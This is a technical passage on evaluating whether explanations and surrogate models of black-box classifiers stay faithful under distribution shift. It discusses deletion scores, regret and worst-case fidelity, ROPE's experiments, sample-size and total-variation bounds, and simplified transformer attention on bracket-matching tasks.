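A structural distance compares the form of two models, such as their coefficients or rules. If $E$ and $B$ are fixed, no shift changes this distance, so it can't measure a loss of fidelity on new data. It is useful for comparing explanations fitted to different data, or for checking an explanation against a readable $B$.

Lakkaraju and colleagues checked explanations by comparing their structure with that of the black box. They trained a readable model on bail data from one state, treated it as the black box, and fitted explanations to it using data from another state. When the black box was a logistic regression, the distance between its coefficients and the explanation's was 2.69 for ROPE's logistic explanation and 4.37 for LIME. When the black box was a set of rules, it shared an average of 6.2 rules with ROPE's explanation and 4.4 with one from MUSE, an earlier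 rule-based method. To test whether explanations stayed stable when refitted, they also added a little noise to synthetic data, fitted the explanations again, and compared the structures.

The comparison of coefficients works because a linear function has only one set of coefficients once the features and their units are fixed. If two linear models have the same intercept,

$$\lvert E(x) - B(x) \rvert = \lvert (w_E - w_B) \cdot x \rvert \leq \lVert w_E - w_B \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert$$

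so a distance of 0.01 limits the difference in outputs to 0.1 for every input of length up to 10, whatever the distribution. The distance can also reveal a problem that fidelity on $P$ would miss. When two features are always equal on $P$, the coefficients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ produce the same outputs there, but they are $\sqrt{2}$ apart.

If only the labels matter, the representation is no longer unique. Doubling every coefficient and the intercept of a logistic regression changes its probabilities but none of its labels, and the distance between the two versions can be arbitrarily large.

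For rules, the problem is worse. Suppose a model labels patients high risk unless they have all or none of three symptoms: fever, cough and wheezing. Two sets of rules describe it:

- High risk if the patient has fever but no cough, cough but no wheezing, or wheezing but no fever.
- High risk if the patient has cough but no fever, wheezing but no cough, or fever but no wheezing.

Both return the same label for every possible patient but share no rules, and neither has a shorter equivalent of the same form. If $B$ is one and $E$ is the other, fidelity is 100% on every distribution but the rule match is zero. Counting shared rules also doesn't penalise extra ones, so a long explanation can score well by including many candidates.

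Comparing structures therefore requires a standard form that equivalent models share. McTavish and colleagues convert each decision tree into the smallest equivalent set of rules and compare those sets. As the symptom example shows, a tree can have more than one smallest set. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* points out that their method can then report a difference between equivalent trees, unless the program sorts the candidate rules and always breaks ties in the same way. The full list of rules that suffice for the label and can't be shortened is unique. For the symptom model, this list contains six rules, three from each smallest set. But for some trees the list grows exponentially with the size of the tree and becomes too long to read. Comparing the outputs of two trees can establish whether they are equivalent without a standard form.

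If $E$ is meant to describe which outputs $B$ returns, two explanations with equal outputs are the same explanation, and a score shouldn't penalize a method for switching between them. They should count as different if people carry out $E$ as a procedure. For example, the two trees that answer "yes" when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both true test them in opposite orders. If $X_1$ is an expensive scan and $X_2$ a question about age, a clinic would much prefer to start with the question. McTavish and colleagues note that the order also matters when values are missing. Suppose the features are independent, each is true half the time, and a new hospital has no record of $X_1$ for 30% of its patients. The tree that starts with $X_1$ can't give an answer for any of them. The other fails for only 15% of all patients, because a false $X_2$ settles the answer. The two trees agree on every complete record,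 so no loss computed on complete records can detect this difference.

### Scores based on deleting parts of the input

An explanation that highlights words or pixels has no output $E(x)$ to compare with $B(x)$. Researchers often test it by deletion instead. If the highlighted words matter to $B$, removing them should lower its confidence, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that $B$ gives to its original label for the full text, $p(x \setminus R)$ the probability without the highlighted words $R$, $p(R)$ the probability with only those words, and $p(\varnothing)$ the probability for an empty text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, use two scores equivalent to these:

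$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max(0,\, p(x) - p(x \setminus R))}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\, p(x) - p(R))}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}$$

where $p(x)$ exceeds $p(\varnothing)$. If the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.65, 0.86 and 0.50, comprehensiveness is $0.30/0.45 \approx 0.67$ and sufficiency is $1 - 0.09/0.45 = 0.80$.

Deleting words is itself a distribution shift. A review with a fifth of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so $B$'s confidence may fall because the text is strange rather than because the missing words were important.

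Chrysostomou and Aletras trained a language model to classify reviews from one source, then tested five highlighting methods on reviews from that source and from two others. They expected the scores to fall on unfamiliar sources, but in many cases the scores rose. They also scored randomly chosen words, and those scores often rose as well. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, comprehensiveness was:

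| Test texts | Random words | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Single sentences (SST) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLift, which compares a network's internal activity with its activity on a blank input, scores 0.04 higher than random words on all three sources, so the rise in its score from 0.16 to 0.23 is not an improvement relative to them. Scaled attention, which multiplies the weight the model gives each word by a gradient, beat random words on every test set. In another test, with a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and applied to grocery reviews, DeepLift scored 0.25 and random words scored 0.27.

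One possible reason for the rises is that the formula's denominator shrinks if $B$ is less confident on unfamiliar text. With an empty-text probability of 0.50, a drop of 0.05 counts as 0.11 when $p(x)$ is 0.95 but as 0.50 when it is 0.60. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method only if it beats random words. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely, because deleting the most important words may produce stranger text than deleting random ones. Their experiment also recomputes the highlights for every text, so it tests how well a method works on new data, not whether one fixed explanation still holds.

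Deletion scores for images can have a similar problem. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, kept a pedestrian detector fixed and explained 300 detections from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. The score was the area under the curve of the detector's response as the most important pixels turned black, with a smaller area indicating a better explanation. The correlation between this area and the strength of the original detection was 0.82 on one dataset and 0.70 on the other. A weak detection starts the curve low, so the area is small whatever the quality of the explanation. Florez-Zela therefore compared the datasets within groups of detections of similar strength. For the main explanation method, the area was still larger on PIE, by 0.034 to 0.048 in the three middle groups. This suggests that the explanations were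 less faithful on PIE, but the detector may also respond differently to black patches in the two kinds of scene.

### Repairs to deletion scores

One repair is to delete less of the input when testing an explanation. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) studies models whose inputs are graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. In one dataset, a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms makes a molecule likely to cause mutations, and the correct explanation consists of just two bonds. The usual sufficiency test runs the model on those two bonds alone, although the model was trained on whole molecules.

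Zheng and colleagues instead remove each bond in the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$ and measure the average drop in the model's confidence. For the counterpart of sufficiency, they leave the explanation whole and keep each bond outside it with probability $\alpha_2$. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the old scores, while $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves the graph unchanged, so the scores measure nothing. They used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$.

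The scores were tested on graphs with known correct explanations, which were damaged by varying amounts to check whether more damage led to a lower score. A perfect score would have a rank correlation of −1 with the damage. Across two types of network and four datasets, the old removal score had correlations from −1.00 to 1.00, and half of them were positive. The new score had a correlation of −0.99 or −1.00 in seven of the eight cases and 1.00 in the eighth, where it ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order.

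Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network in the eighth case had generalised poorly. If so, the test may be partly at fault, because the "correct" explanation is the part of the graph that determines the true label, and a poor network may rely on something else. A score that was faithful to the network would then disagree with the benchmark, for the same reason that fidelity and accuracy can differ. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the new scores share a defect with the old ones, because both give the best possible result to an explanation that highlights the whole graph.

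Other repairs change the model or the replacement for the deleted part. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes the main ones. ROAR retrains the model on damaged inputs so that they become familiar. ROAD avoids retraining, because the shape of the deleted area can reveal the answer (a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird), and fills the hole with estimated content instead. The 2026 paper's own method regenerates the whole input. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model before scoring, which greatly reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Retraining and fine-tuning are a problem for an auditor, because the score then describes a model other than the $B$ in use.

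*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of what replaces the deleted part can decide which explanation scores best, even for a linear model. For $B(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the input $(1, 5)$, setting a feature to zero changes the output by 2 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 1 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ seems more important. Both rankings are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the input.

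Picard and colleagues found that, on photographs, none of the standard replacements both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. Replacements that removed more information moved the images further from that data. Their replacement, an image designed to leave the network's last layers inactive, improves this trade-off but requires access to the network's internals.

With text, the way words are removed can affect the size of a score more than the ranking of methods. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), one method's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584 when a mask symbol replaced the removed words, but the stronger methods still scored higher than randomly chosen words.

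*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and it requires the interventions to be valid for the model. For masking, that means the model saw masked text during training. A developer can arrange this in advance, but an auditor who receives a finished model can only compare several replacements for the masked text and a random baseline to see whether the ranking of explanations stays the same.

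## Scoring an explanation: worst level, drop and regret

With a shift set and a loss, an auditor can measure an explanation on each shifted dataset, but this produces a list of numbers. To call one explanation more robust than another, the auditor needs a rule that turns each list into a score. If $F_Q(E)$ is the fidelity of $E$ on $Q$, three natural scores are

$$\text{worst level} = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} F_Q(E), \qquad \text{drop}_Q = F_P(E) - F_Q(E), \qquad \text{regret}_Q = L_Q(E) - \min_{E' \in \mathcal{C}} L_Q(E')$$

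The worst level is another name for worst-case fidelity. The drop is how much the fidelity of $E$ falls from the original data to new data, often given as a percentage of $F_P(E)$. Regret compares $E$ with the best explanation that someone who knew $Q$ could have picked from the same class. For a set of distributions, the auditor takes the largest drop and the largest regret.

These scores can disagree completely. Suppose a hospital has to choose one of three rule lists, and the shift set contains its own data and those of one other hospital:

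| Rule list | Fidelity, own data | Fidelity, other hospital | Worst level | Drop | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 70% | 70% | 10 points | 15 points |
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 35 points |
| Specialised | 95% | 65% | 65% | 30 points | 5 points |

The balanced list has the best worst level, the constant list has the best drop, and the specialised list has the best regret. The constant list labels every patient low risk, and $B$ happens to label 60% of patients low risk at both hospitals, so the list's fidelity doesn't fall.

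The drop can shrink just because an explanation gets worse on the original data, so a smaller drop doesn't always mean a better explanation. Still, when the drop is small, the fidelity a developer published for the original data is a good guide to fidelity on the new data, whether it is high or low.

Regret is the only one of these scores that shows whether a better explanation was available, so a high regret is a reason to refit. Suppose $B$ labels patients high risk if they have exactly one of two symptoms, fever and rash, and an explanation may contain at most one condition. At the original hospital 5% of patients have a rash, so the rule "fever" has a fidelity of 95%. At a new hospital each symptom occurs in half of the patients, independently of the other. The fidelity of "fever" falls to 50%, but every other rule in the class, including the constant ones, also has a fidelity of 50%.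 The regret is therefore zero, which means that refitting would not help and the hospital needs a longer explanation.

The same comparison would show whether the linear surrogate in Eshbaugh's housing experiment failed to transfer to low incomes or no linear model could have fitted the network there.

Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on the class of explanations. In a class that contains only the constant rule, that rule has zero regret everywhere. Adding better explanations to the class raises the rule's regret, even though the rule hasn't changed. Regret is therefore a poor way to compare a short tree with a long one, and it should be reported alongside fidelity. If the class contains an exact copy of $B$, the lowest possible loss is zero on every $Q$, so regret equals loss.

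### Minimising the largest regret

The main work on regret under distribution shift concerns ordinary prediction. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose replacing the worst-case loss with the worst-case regret:

$$\min_{E \in \mathcal{C}} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \Big[L_Q(E) - \min_{E' \in \mathcal{C}} L_Q(E')\Big]$$

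Their example of why this matters carries over to explanations. At one hospital, $B$ gives every patient a risk score of 0.1. At another, it gives half of the patients 0 and the other half 1, for reasons too complicated for any explanation in the class. The class contains two explanations, which give everyone 0.3 or everyone 0.6. With squared error, the results are:

| Explanation | Loss, first hospital | Loss, second hospital | Highest loss | Highest regret |
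|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case definition selects 0.6, which lowers the loss by 0.03 at the second hospital and raises it by 0.21 at the first. No constant can have a loss below 0.25 at the second hospital, so that hospital determines the maximum even though its loss can be reduced only slightly. In Agarwal and Zhang's setting, the unavoidable loss comes from noise in the data. $B$ returns the same output every time, so a surrogate faces no such noise, but the part of $B$ that the class can't express has the same effect.

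Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimising regret leads to a worse choice. Suppose three explanations have losses of 0, 0.5 and 0.51 on one dataset and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimising regret selects the explanation with losses of 0.5 and 0.9. The worst-case definition selects the one with losses of 0.51 and 0.4, which is almost as good on the first dataset and far better on the second.

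Some authors use "regret" for a different quantity. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) distinguishes ex-ante regret, the kind defined here, from ex-post regret, which compares a choice with the best choice for each single outcome. Ex-post regret is useless for most explanations of classifiers. If the class contains "always high risk" and "always low risk", one of them matches $B$ on any single patient, so the benchmark has zero loss and the regret equals the loss.

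Ex-ante regret can be hard to compute because an optimiser has to search over both distributions and rival explanations. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that evaluating it over a 1-Wasserstein set is NP-hard for losses that are the maximum of several linear functions, although the worst-case loss remains tractable for these losses. The difficulty mostly disappears with a short list of named datasets, because an auditor can fit one new explanation to each dataset and subtract its loss from the original explanation's loss on that dataset.

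For linear surrogates, the newest results suggest that minimising the worst loss usually does reasonably well on regret too. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study squared error over a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$. For a model with one output and a small $\varepsilon$, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is about $\kappa\varepsilon^2$, where

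$$\kappa = 1 + \lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

Here $w$ contains the coefficients of the ordinary fit, $\sigma^2$ is its average squared error, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix. This eigenvalue is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others. Take two features with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. If the features are uncorrelated, $\kappa$ is 2.1. If their correlation is 0.99, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.01 and $\kappa$ is 12. Correlated features therefore make some regret unavoidable.

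Nietert and Kuhn show that with one output, minimising the worst-case loss comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee for all problems with a given $\kappa$. With many outputs, it can do worse than the best guarantee by a factor that grows with the number of outputs, and the ordinary fit can have arbitrarily large regret. Their shifts may change the outcomes separately from the inputs, whereas a surrogate's target is always $B(x)$. The guarantees still hold for the smaller set of shifts that a fixed $B$ allows, but the failures may depend on shifts outside that set.

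### What ROPE's experiments measured

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed ROPE to optimise the worst level, but they judge robustness by the percentage drop. Their main experiment uses three pairs of real populations: defendants from two states, patients from two counties and about 19,000 students from two school districts. The school records cover marks, absences and suspensions from grades 6 to 8, and the label is whether the student finished high school on time. For each pair, they chose one population at random as the original data, built the explanations on it and measured their fidelity on both populations. The black box was a five-layer neural network.

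They compared ROPE with three existing methods:

- LIME fits a linear model near one input.
- SHAP also explains one prediction at a time, by splitting it into contributions from the features that add up to the output.
- MUSE produces nested rules. An outer condition such as "under 50" picks out a group, and inner rules assign labels within it. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) argues that this nesting gives higher fidelity for the same length than a flat set of rules.

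To turn LIME and SHAP into global explanations, a selection procedure picks $K$ representative inputs and combines their local models. ROPE came in four versions: one logistic regression, one decision set, or $K$ of either, each fitted to its own cluster of the data. A standard statistical criterion set $K$, which was the same for all methods with several local models, and MUSE had $K$ outer rules. Each cell gives fidelity on the original data, fidelity on the shifted data and the percentage drop:

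| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 (19.0%) | 0.68 → 0.57 (16.2%) | 0.81 → 0.69 (14.8%) |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 (13.2%) | 0.67 → 0.59 (11.9%) | 0.83 → 0.68 (18.1%) |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 (21.3%) | 0.66 → 0.51 (22.7%) | 0.79 → 0.61 (22.8%) |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 (3.3%) | 0.57 → 0.57 (0.0%) | 0.70 → 0.68 (2.9%) |
| ROPE, one decision set | 0.64 → 0.61 (4.7%) | 0.65 → 0.63 (3.1%) | 0.73 → 0.69 (5.5%) |
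| ROPE, several logistic models | 0.79 → 0.74 (6.3%) | 0.70 → 0.69 (1.4%) | 0.82 → 0.76 (7.3%) |
| ROPE, several decision sets | 0.82 → 0.77 (6.1%) | 0.73 → 0.71 (2.7%) | 0.84 → 0.78 (7.1%) |

By percentage drop, the single logistic model is the most robust explanation on all three datasets, but it is also the least faithful on the original data each time. On the school data, its fidelity stays at 0.57 while SHAP's falls from 0.67 to 0.59, so SHAP is still more faithful after the shift. A score of 0.57 is not much better than guessing between two labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't report how often the network predicted each label, so a rule that always predicts the same label may have done as well.

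The version with several decision sets has the highest worst level on every dataset, which supports ROPE more convincingly than the drops do. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not report regret, but the table gives some information about it. LIME's global explanation and ROPE's several logistic models have the same form, $K$ linear models with a rule that sends each input to the nearest representative. On the shifted data, ROPE's version was more faithful by 10 points for bail, 12 for school and 7 for health, so LIME's regret was at least that large. There is no such comparison for the single logistic model, and its 0.59 on the bail data may be close to the best that one logistic model can do.

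Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that ROPE achieves robustness without sacrificing fidelity on the original data. This holds for the versions with several local models, except that the logistic version scored 0.82 on the health data, slightly below SHAP's 0.83. The single global models did sacrifice fidelity, scoring below all three baselines on the original data for every dataset.

Size explains much of that difference, since the baselines had $K$ parts and the single models had one. A fair test of how much fidelity on $P$ is lost to robustness would compare two explanations of the same form, one fitted with ROPE's objective and one fitted in the ordinary way. The experiments don't include this comparison, but the ordinary fit has the lowest loss on $P$ in its class by definition, so a robust fit can at best equal it there. The higher original fidelity of ROPE's larger versions must therefore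 come from something other than the robust objective. LIME and SHAP fit each local model to the area around one input, whereas ROPE fits each one to the whole cluster on which the test then uses it. MUSE also gives up some fidelity for readability, which it measures in seven ways according to *How do I fool you?* (2019).

The main table has no error bars. Sampling error is probably small, because with 9,500 students in a district the 95% margin for a fidelity of 0.57 is about one percentage point. Retraining the network or refitting the explanations could change the results by more. The paper tests only three shifts, each in one direction. The percentages in the main table match those calculated from fidelities rounded to two decimals, so the reported drop of 0.0% could be anything up to about 1.7%. The paper also omits the values of $s_0$ and $\delta_{\max}$, so readers can't tell how large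 a shift ROPE was set to handle.

With three other kinds of black box, fidelity again dropped less for ROPE (at most 4.3%) than for the baselines (at least 10.8%). The level of fidelity after the shift varied more with the black box. When it was a support vector machine, even ROPE's single logistic model was more faithful than every baseline (0.79 against at most 0.73 on the bail data). With boosted trees or random forests, the single logistic model was less faithful than LIME on all three datasets.

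### Synthetic shifts and known models

To control the size of the shift, Lakkaraju and colleagues generated 5,000 inputs with 2 to 10 normally distributed features, gave them random labels and trained a network on this data. They changed the features' correlations, means or variances and averaged the percentage drop in fidelity over 100 runs. When correlations changed, ROPE's fidelity fell by less than 10%, while MUSE's fell the most, closely followed by LIME's and SHAP's. When means or variances changed, LIME and SHAP came closer to ROPE.

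With random labels, the network can learn only accidents of the sample. A short explanation may then match it only slightly more often than a constant would, which leaves the score little room to fall. Readers can't check this because the graphs show only percentage drops. The correlation test draws a single correlation between −1 and 1 for all pairs of features. With ten features, that correlation can't be below $-1/9$, so about 44% of the draws are impossible. The paper doesn't explain what happened to them.

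In the tests with readable models as black boxes, the explanation class contained an exact copy of the black box, which would have a coefficient distance of zero. When the black box consisted of several logistic models, the average distance was still 2.93 for ROPE's matching version, 4.73 for its single model and about 5 for LIME and SHAP. With enough varied data, an ordinary logistic regression fitted to the probabilities of a single logistic black box would recover it exactly, so the test doesn't show that recovery requires a worst-case objective. In the stability test, ROPE's explanations before and after the added noise were 18% to 21% more similar than those of the baselines.

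### Size, fidelity and coverage

On the bail data, replacing one logistic model with several raised ROPE's post-shift fidelity from 0.59 to 0.74, but gave the reader more models to study. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between size, fidelity and coverage (the part of the input space that an explanation is supposed to describe). Improving one usually worsens another. For example, a short explanation can be very faithful if it covers only a small region, and a set of them can cover the whole input space, but the set is longer to read.

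Their demonstration uses a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They drew circles of different sizes around one input, sampled 2,000 points in each and fitted a logistic regression to the network's labels for those points. Fidelity generally fell as the circle grew. The coefficient of one feature also changed sign, from negative in the small circles to positive in the largest. The two explanations would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about that feature, each correct for a different region.

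Explanations that cover wider neighbourhoods fit worse but have a smaller gap in fit between old and new inputs, so they look better by drop than by level. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) bounds the loss of local explanations on unseen inputs from the same distribution as the sample they were fitted to. The bound adds a penalty to the loss on the sample, proportional to a factor between 1 and $\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ data points. The factor is 1 if all the neighbourhoods are identical. If none overlap, it is $\sqrt{m}$, which cancels the usual benefit of more data.

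The theorem doesn't cover a change of distribution, and ROPE's results under such a change don't show a consistent pattern. For the neural network, the several logistic models had larger drops than the single logistic model on all three datasets, but for boosted trees their drops were smaller.

A shift can also change coverage without affecting fidelity. Suppose a rule list applies only to patients under 70 and matches $B$ on 95% of them at every hospital. If 90% of patients are under 70 at the first hospital and 50% at the second, the list's drop is zero, but it gives no answer for half of the second hospital's patients. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of test cases with an acceptable fit and flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. An auditor should report that share for the shifted data too.

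### Measuring fidelity without true labels

The auditor can measure fidelity at the new hospital by running both models on its inputs and counting the matches. Accuracy is much harder to determine without true labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that unlabelled data identify a classifier's accuracy after a shift only if assumptions about the shift determine the new rule from inputs to labels. The same new inputs can be consistent with both a covariate shift and a change in how common each label is, and these imply different accuracies. Their method, which counts how often the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but it must also fail on some shifts. Fidelity avoids this problem because the auditor can query $B$ and use its output as the label.

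The number of inputs required follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If $\hat{F}$ is the share of matches among $n$ independent inputs from $Q$, then

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{F} - F_Q(E)| \geq t\,\big] \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

is enough to be within $t$ of the true fidelity with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For a margin of 0.02 and 95% confidence, this gives $\ln(40)/0.0008$, or 4,612 inputs. The number doesn't depend on how many features there are or how complicated $B$ is. It is also cautious. The usual normal approximation gives about 2,400 inputs when fidelity is 50% and about 460 when it is 95%.

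The worst level requires more data because each dataset adds another chance of a misleading estimate. With ten datasets, the auditor can allow each an error probability of $0.05/10 = 0.005$, for a total of at most 5%. This requires $\ln(400)/0.0008$, or 7,490 inputs from each dataset. With at least 95% probability, all ten estimates are then within 0.02 of their true values, and the lowest estimate is within 0.02 of the true worst level. A drop combines the errors of two estimates, and applying the inequality to their difference gives 9,223 inputs from each of the two distributions for the same margin.

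To estimate regret, the auditor must also split the new inputs, fit a rival explanation to one part and compare it with $E$ on the other. The rival may not be the best explanation in its class, so apart from sampling error, this comparison can underestimate regret but not overestimate it. Fitting the rival with a solver that finds provably optimal trees would reduce the underestimate.

These figures assume that the inputs are a random sample from $Q$ and that nobody used them to fit or choose $E$. Records from one ward in one week may be a poor sample of a hospital, however many there are. The loss must also be bounded, and KL divergence may not be.

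### Bounds before any new data exist

A developer may want a guarantee before the new hospital has sent any records. The only general guarantees then depend on how far $Q$ can be from $P$. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which $E$ and $B$ disagree. Disagreement is $P(A)$ on the original data and $Q(A)$ on the new data. The total variation distance $\text{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of inputs, and $A$ is one such set. Therefore

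$$\text{dis}_Q(E,B) \leq \text{dis}_P(E,B) + \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

For a loss between 0 and $M$, the same argument gives $L_Q(E) \leq L_P(E) + M\,\text{TV}(P,Q)$. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) derives the corresponding bound for a classifier's error, with an extra term for changes in the label rule. That term is zero here because $B$ stays the same. Older versions, such as those in *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) and *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), are looser than necessary because they use a distance twice as large.

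The bound is vacuous once the original disagreement and the distance add up to 1, which happens easily. For example, suppose two features are always equal on $P$ but are independent normal variables on $Q$. All of $P$ then lies on a line that has probability zero under $Q$, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows total disagreement.

Small changes in many features also add up. Suppose the data have 384 independent yes-or-no features, as many as Bastani and colleagues' diabetes data had, and the share of cases with a "yes" rises from 50% to 55% for each feature. One such change gives a distance of 0.05, but all 384 together give about 0.67. An explanation with a fidelity of 95% would then have a guaranteed fidelity of only about 28%, even if it and $B$ both used just one of the features.

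Ben-David and colleagues object that this distance covers every possible set of inputs and can't be estimated reliably from samples of arbitrary distributions. They consider only sets on which two models from a given class $\mathcal{H}$ could disagree. If $E$ and $B$ both belong to $\mathcal{H}$, their disagreement changes by at most the largest difference between any such set's probabilities under $P$ and $Q$. For simple classes, this restricted distance can be much smaller and can be estimated from samples. But $\mathcal{H}$ has to contain $B$. If $B$ is a large neural network, $\mathcal{H}$ is so rich that the restriction may help little, and if $B$ is secret, an auditor can't know which class contains it.

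Mansour and colleagues extend the idea to other losses with their discrepancy distance, the largest change in loss between any two models in the class. For linear models without intercepts and squared error, the calculation is short. If $u$ is the difference between the coefficients of $E$ and $B$, and $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ are the features' second-moment matrices, then

$$L_Q(E) - L_P(E) = u^\top(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\,u \leq \lVert u \rVert^2\,\lVert \Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P \rVert_{\text{op}}$$

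where the last norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue. Take $E(x) = x_1$ and $B(x) = x_2$, with features of mean 0 and variance 1 that are equal on $P$ and independent on $Q$. Then $\lVert u \rVert^2 = 2$ and the norm is 1, so the loss can rise by at most 2. It does rise by exactly 2, from 0. Total variation gives no bound at all in this case, because squared error has no upper limit.

Estimating any of these distances requires inputs from $Q$. Researchers who predict accuracy accept this because unlabelled inputs are easier to get than labels. An auditor evaluating an explanation could use the same inputs to query $B$ and measure fidelity directly, so an estimated distance is useful mainly when the auditor has lost access to $B$.

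Without inputs, the distance has to be assumed. A hospital might expect at most 5% of next year's patients to be of a kind it has never treated, and the rest to resemble this year's. An explanation with 95% fidelity would then match $B$ on at least $0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 90\%$ of next year's patients, even if it were wrong about every patient of a new kind.

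## Experiments on whether simplified accounts of neural networks hold on new inputs

Most of the surrogates so far imitate only $B$'s input-output behavior. Researchers with access to a network's internals often simplify part of its computation instead, leave the rest unchanged, and study the simpler version. The certified and verified circuits are explanations of this kind. As with the hospital's rule list, the question is whether the simplified network $E$ still matches the full network $B$ on unfamiliar inputs.

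Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers. They trained the networks on 200,000 strings of correctly matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched, which may be far back. A known algorithm does this in two layers. The first computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second finds the latest opening bracket at the right depth. The trained networks also had two layers and seemed to use a similar algorithm.

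The looking back happens through attention. The current position has a query vector $q$, and each position $j$ up to that point has a key vector $k_j$. The network turns their products into weights,

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}$$

and uses the weights to average the information from those positions. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

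- Fewer dimensions: they collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, found the few directions that account for most of their size, and removed the rest of each vector.
- Clustering: they sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention: they gave all the weight to the position with the highest score, which requires no data.

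They used two measures of agreement. One was ordinary fidelity, the share of cases in which both networks predict the same symbol. The other was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of attention weights, $a$ and $a'$:

$$\text{JSD}(a, a') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(a \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(a' \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + a')$$

Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite for one-hot attention and is never more than $\ln 2$.

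| Test strings | What is new | Full network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Only the types of bracket | 100% |
| New structures | The order of opening and closing brackets | Almost 100% |
| Greater depth | Nesting beyond ten levels | About 75% |

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the full one in nearly 100% of cases on familiar structures. On new structures their predictions differed much more often, although the full network was still almost always right. Clustering produced a similar gap. Judging the network by either simplification would therefore underestimate how well it handles new structures. One-hot attention matched the network closely on familiar and new structures but not at greater depth, where it was slightly more accurate than the network and so would lead to an overestimate.

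The gap on new structures is weaker evidence about distribution shift than it seems. The strings with familiar structures had at most 30 symbols, because long random strings almost never repeat a structure. When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the training distribution, nearly all its strings had new structures, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new structures. The simplified networks therefore matched the full network less well on $P$ as a whole than on the familiar structures, which were an unusually easy part of $P$. The deeper strings are a clearer case of shift.

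### Why the simplifications err in opposite directions

Let the columns of $V$ be the directions that the dimension-reducing method keeps. Each product of a query and a key then splits into a part that survives and a part that the method drops:

$$q \cdot k = q^\top V V^\top k + q^\top (I - V V^\top)\, k$$

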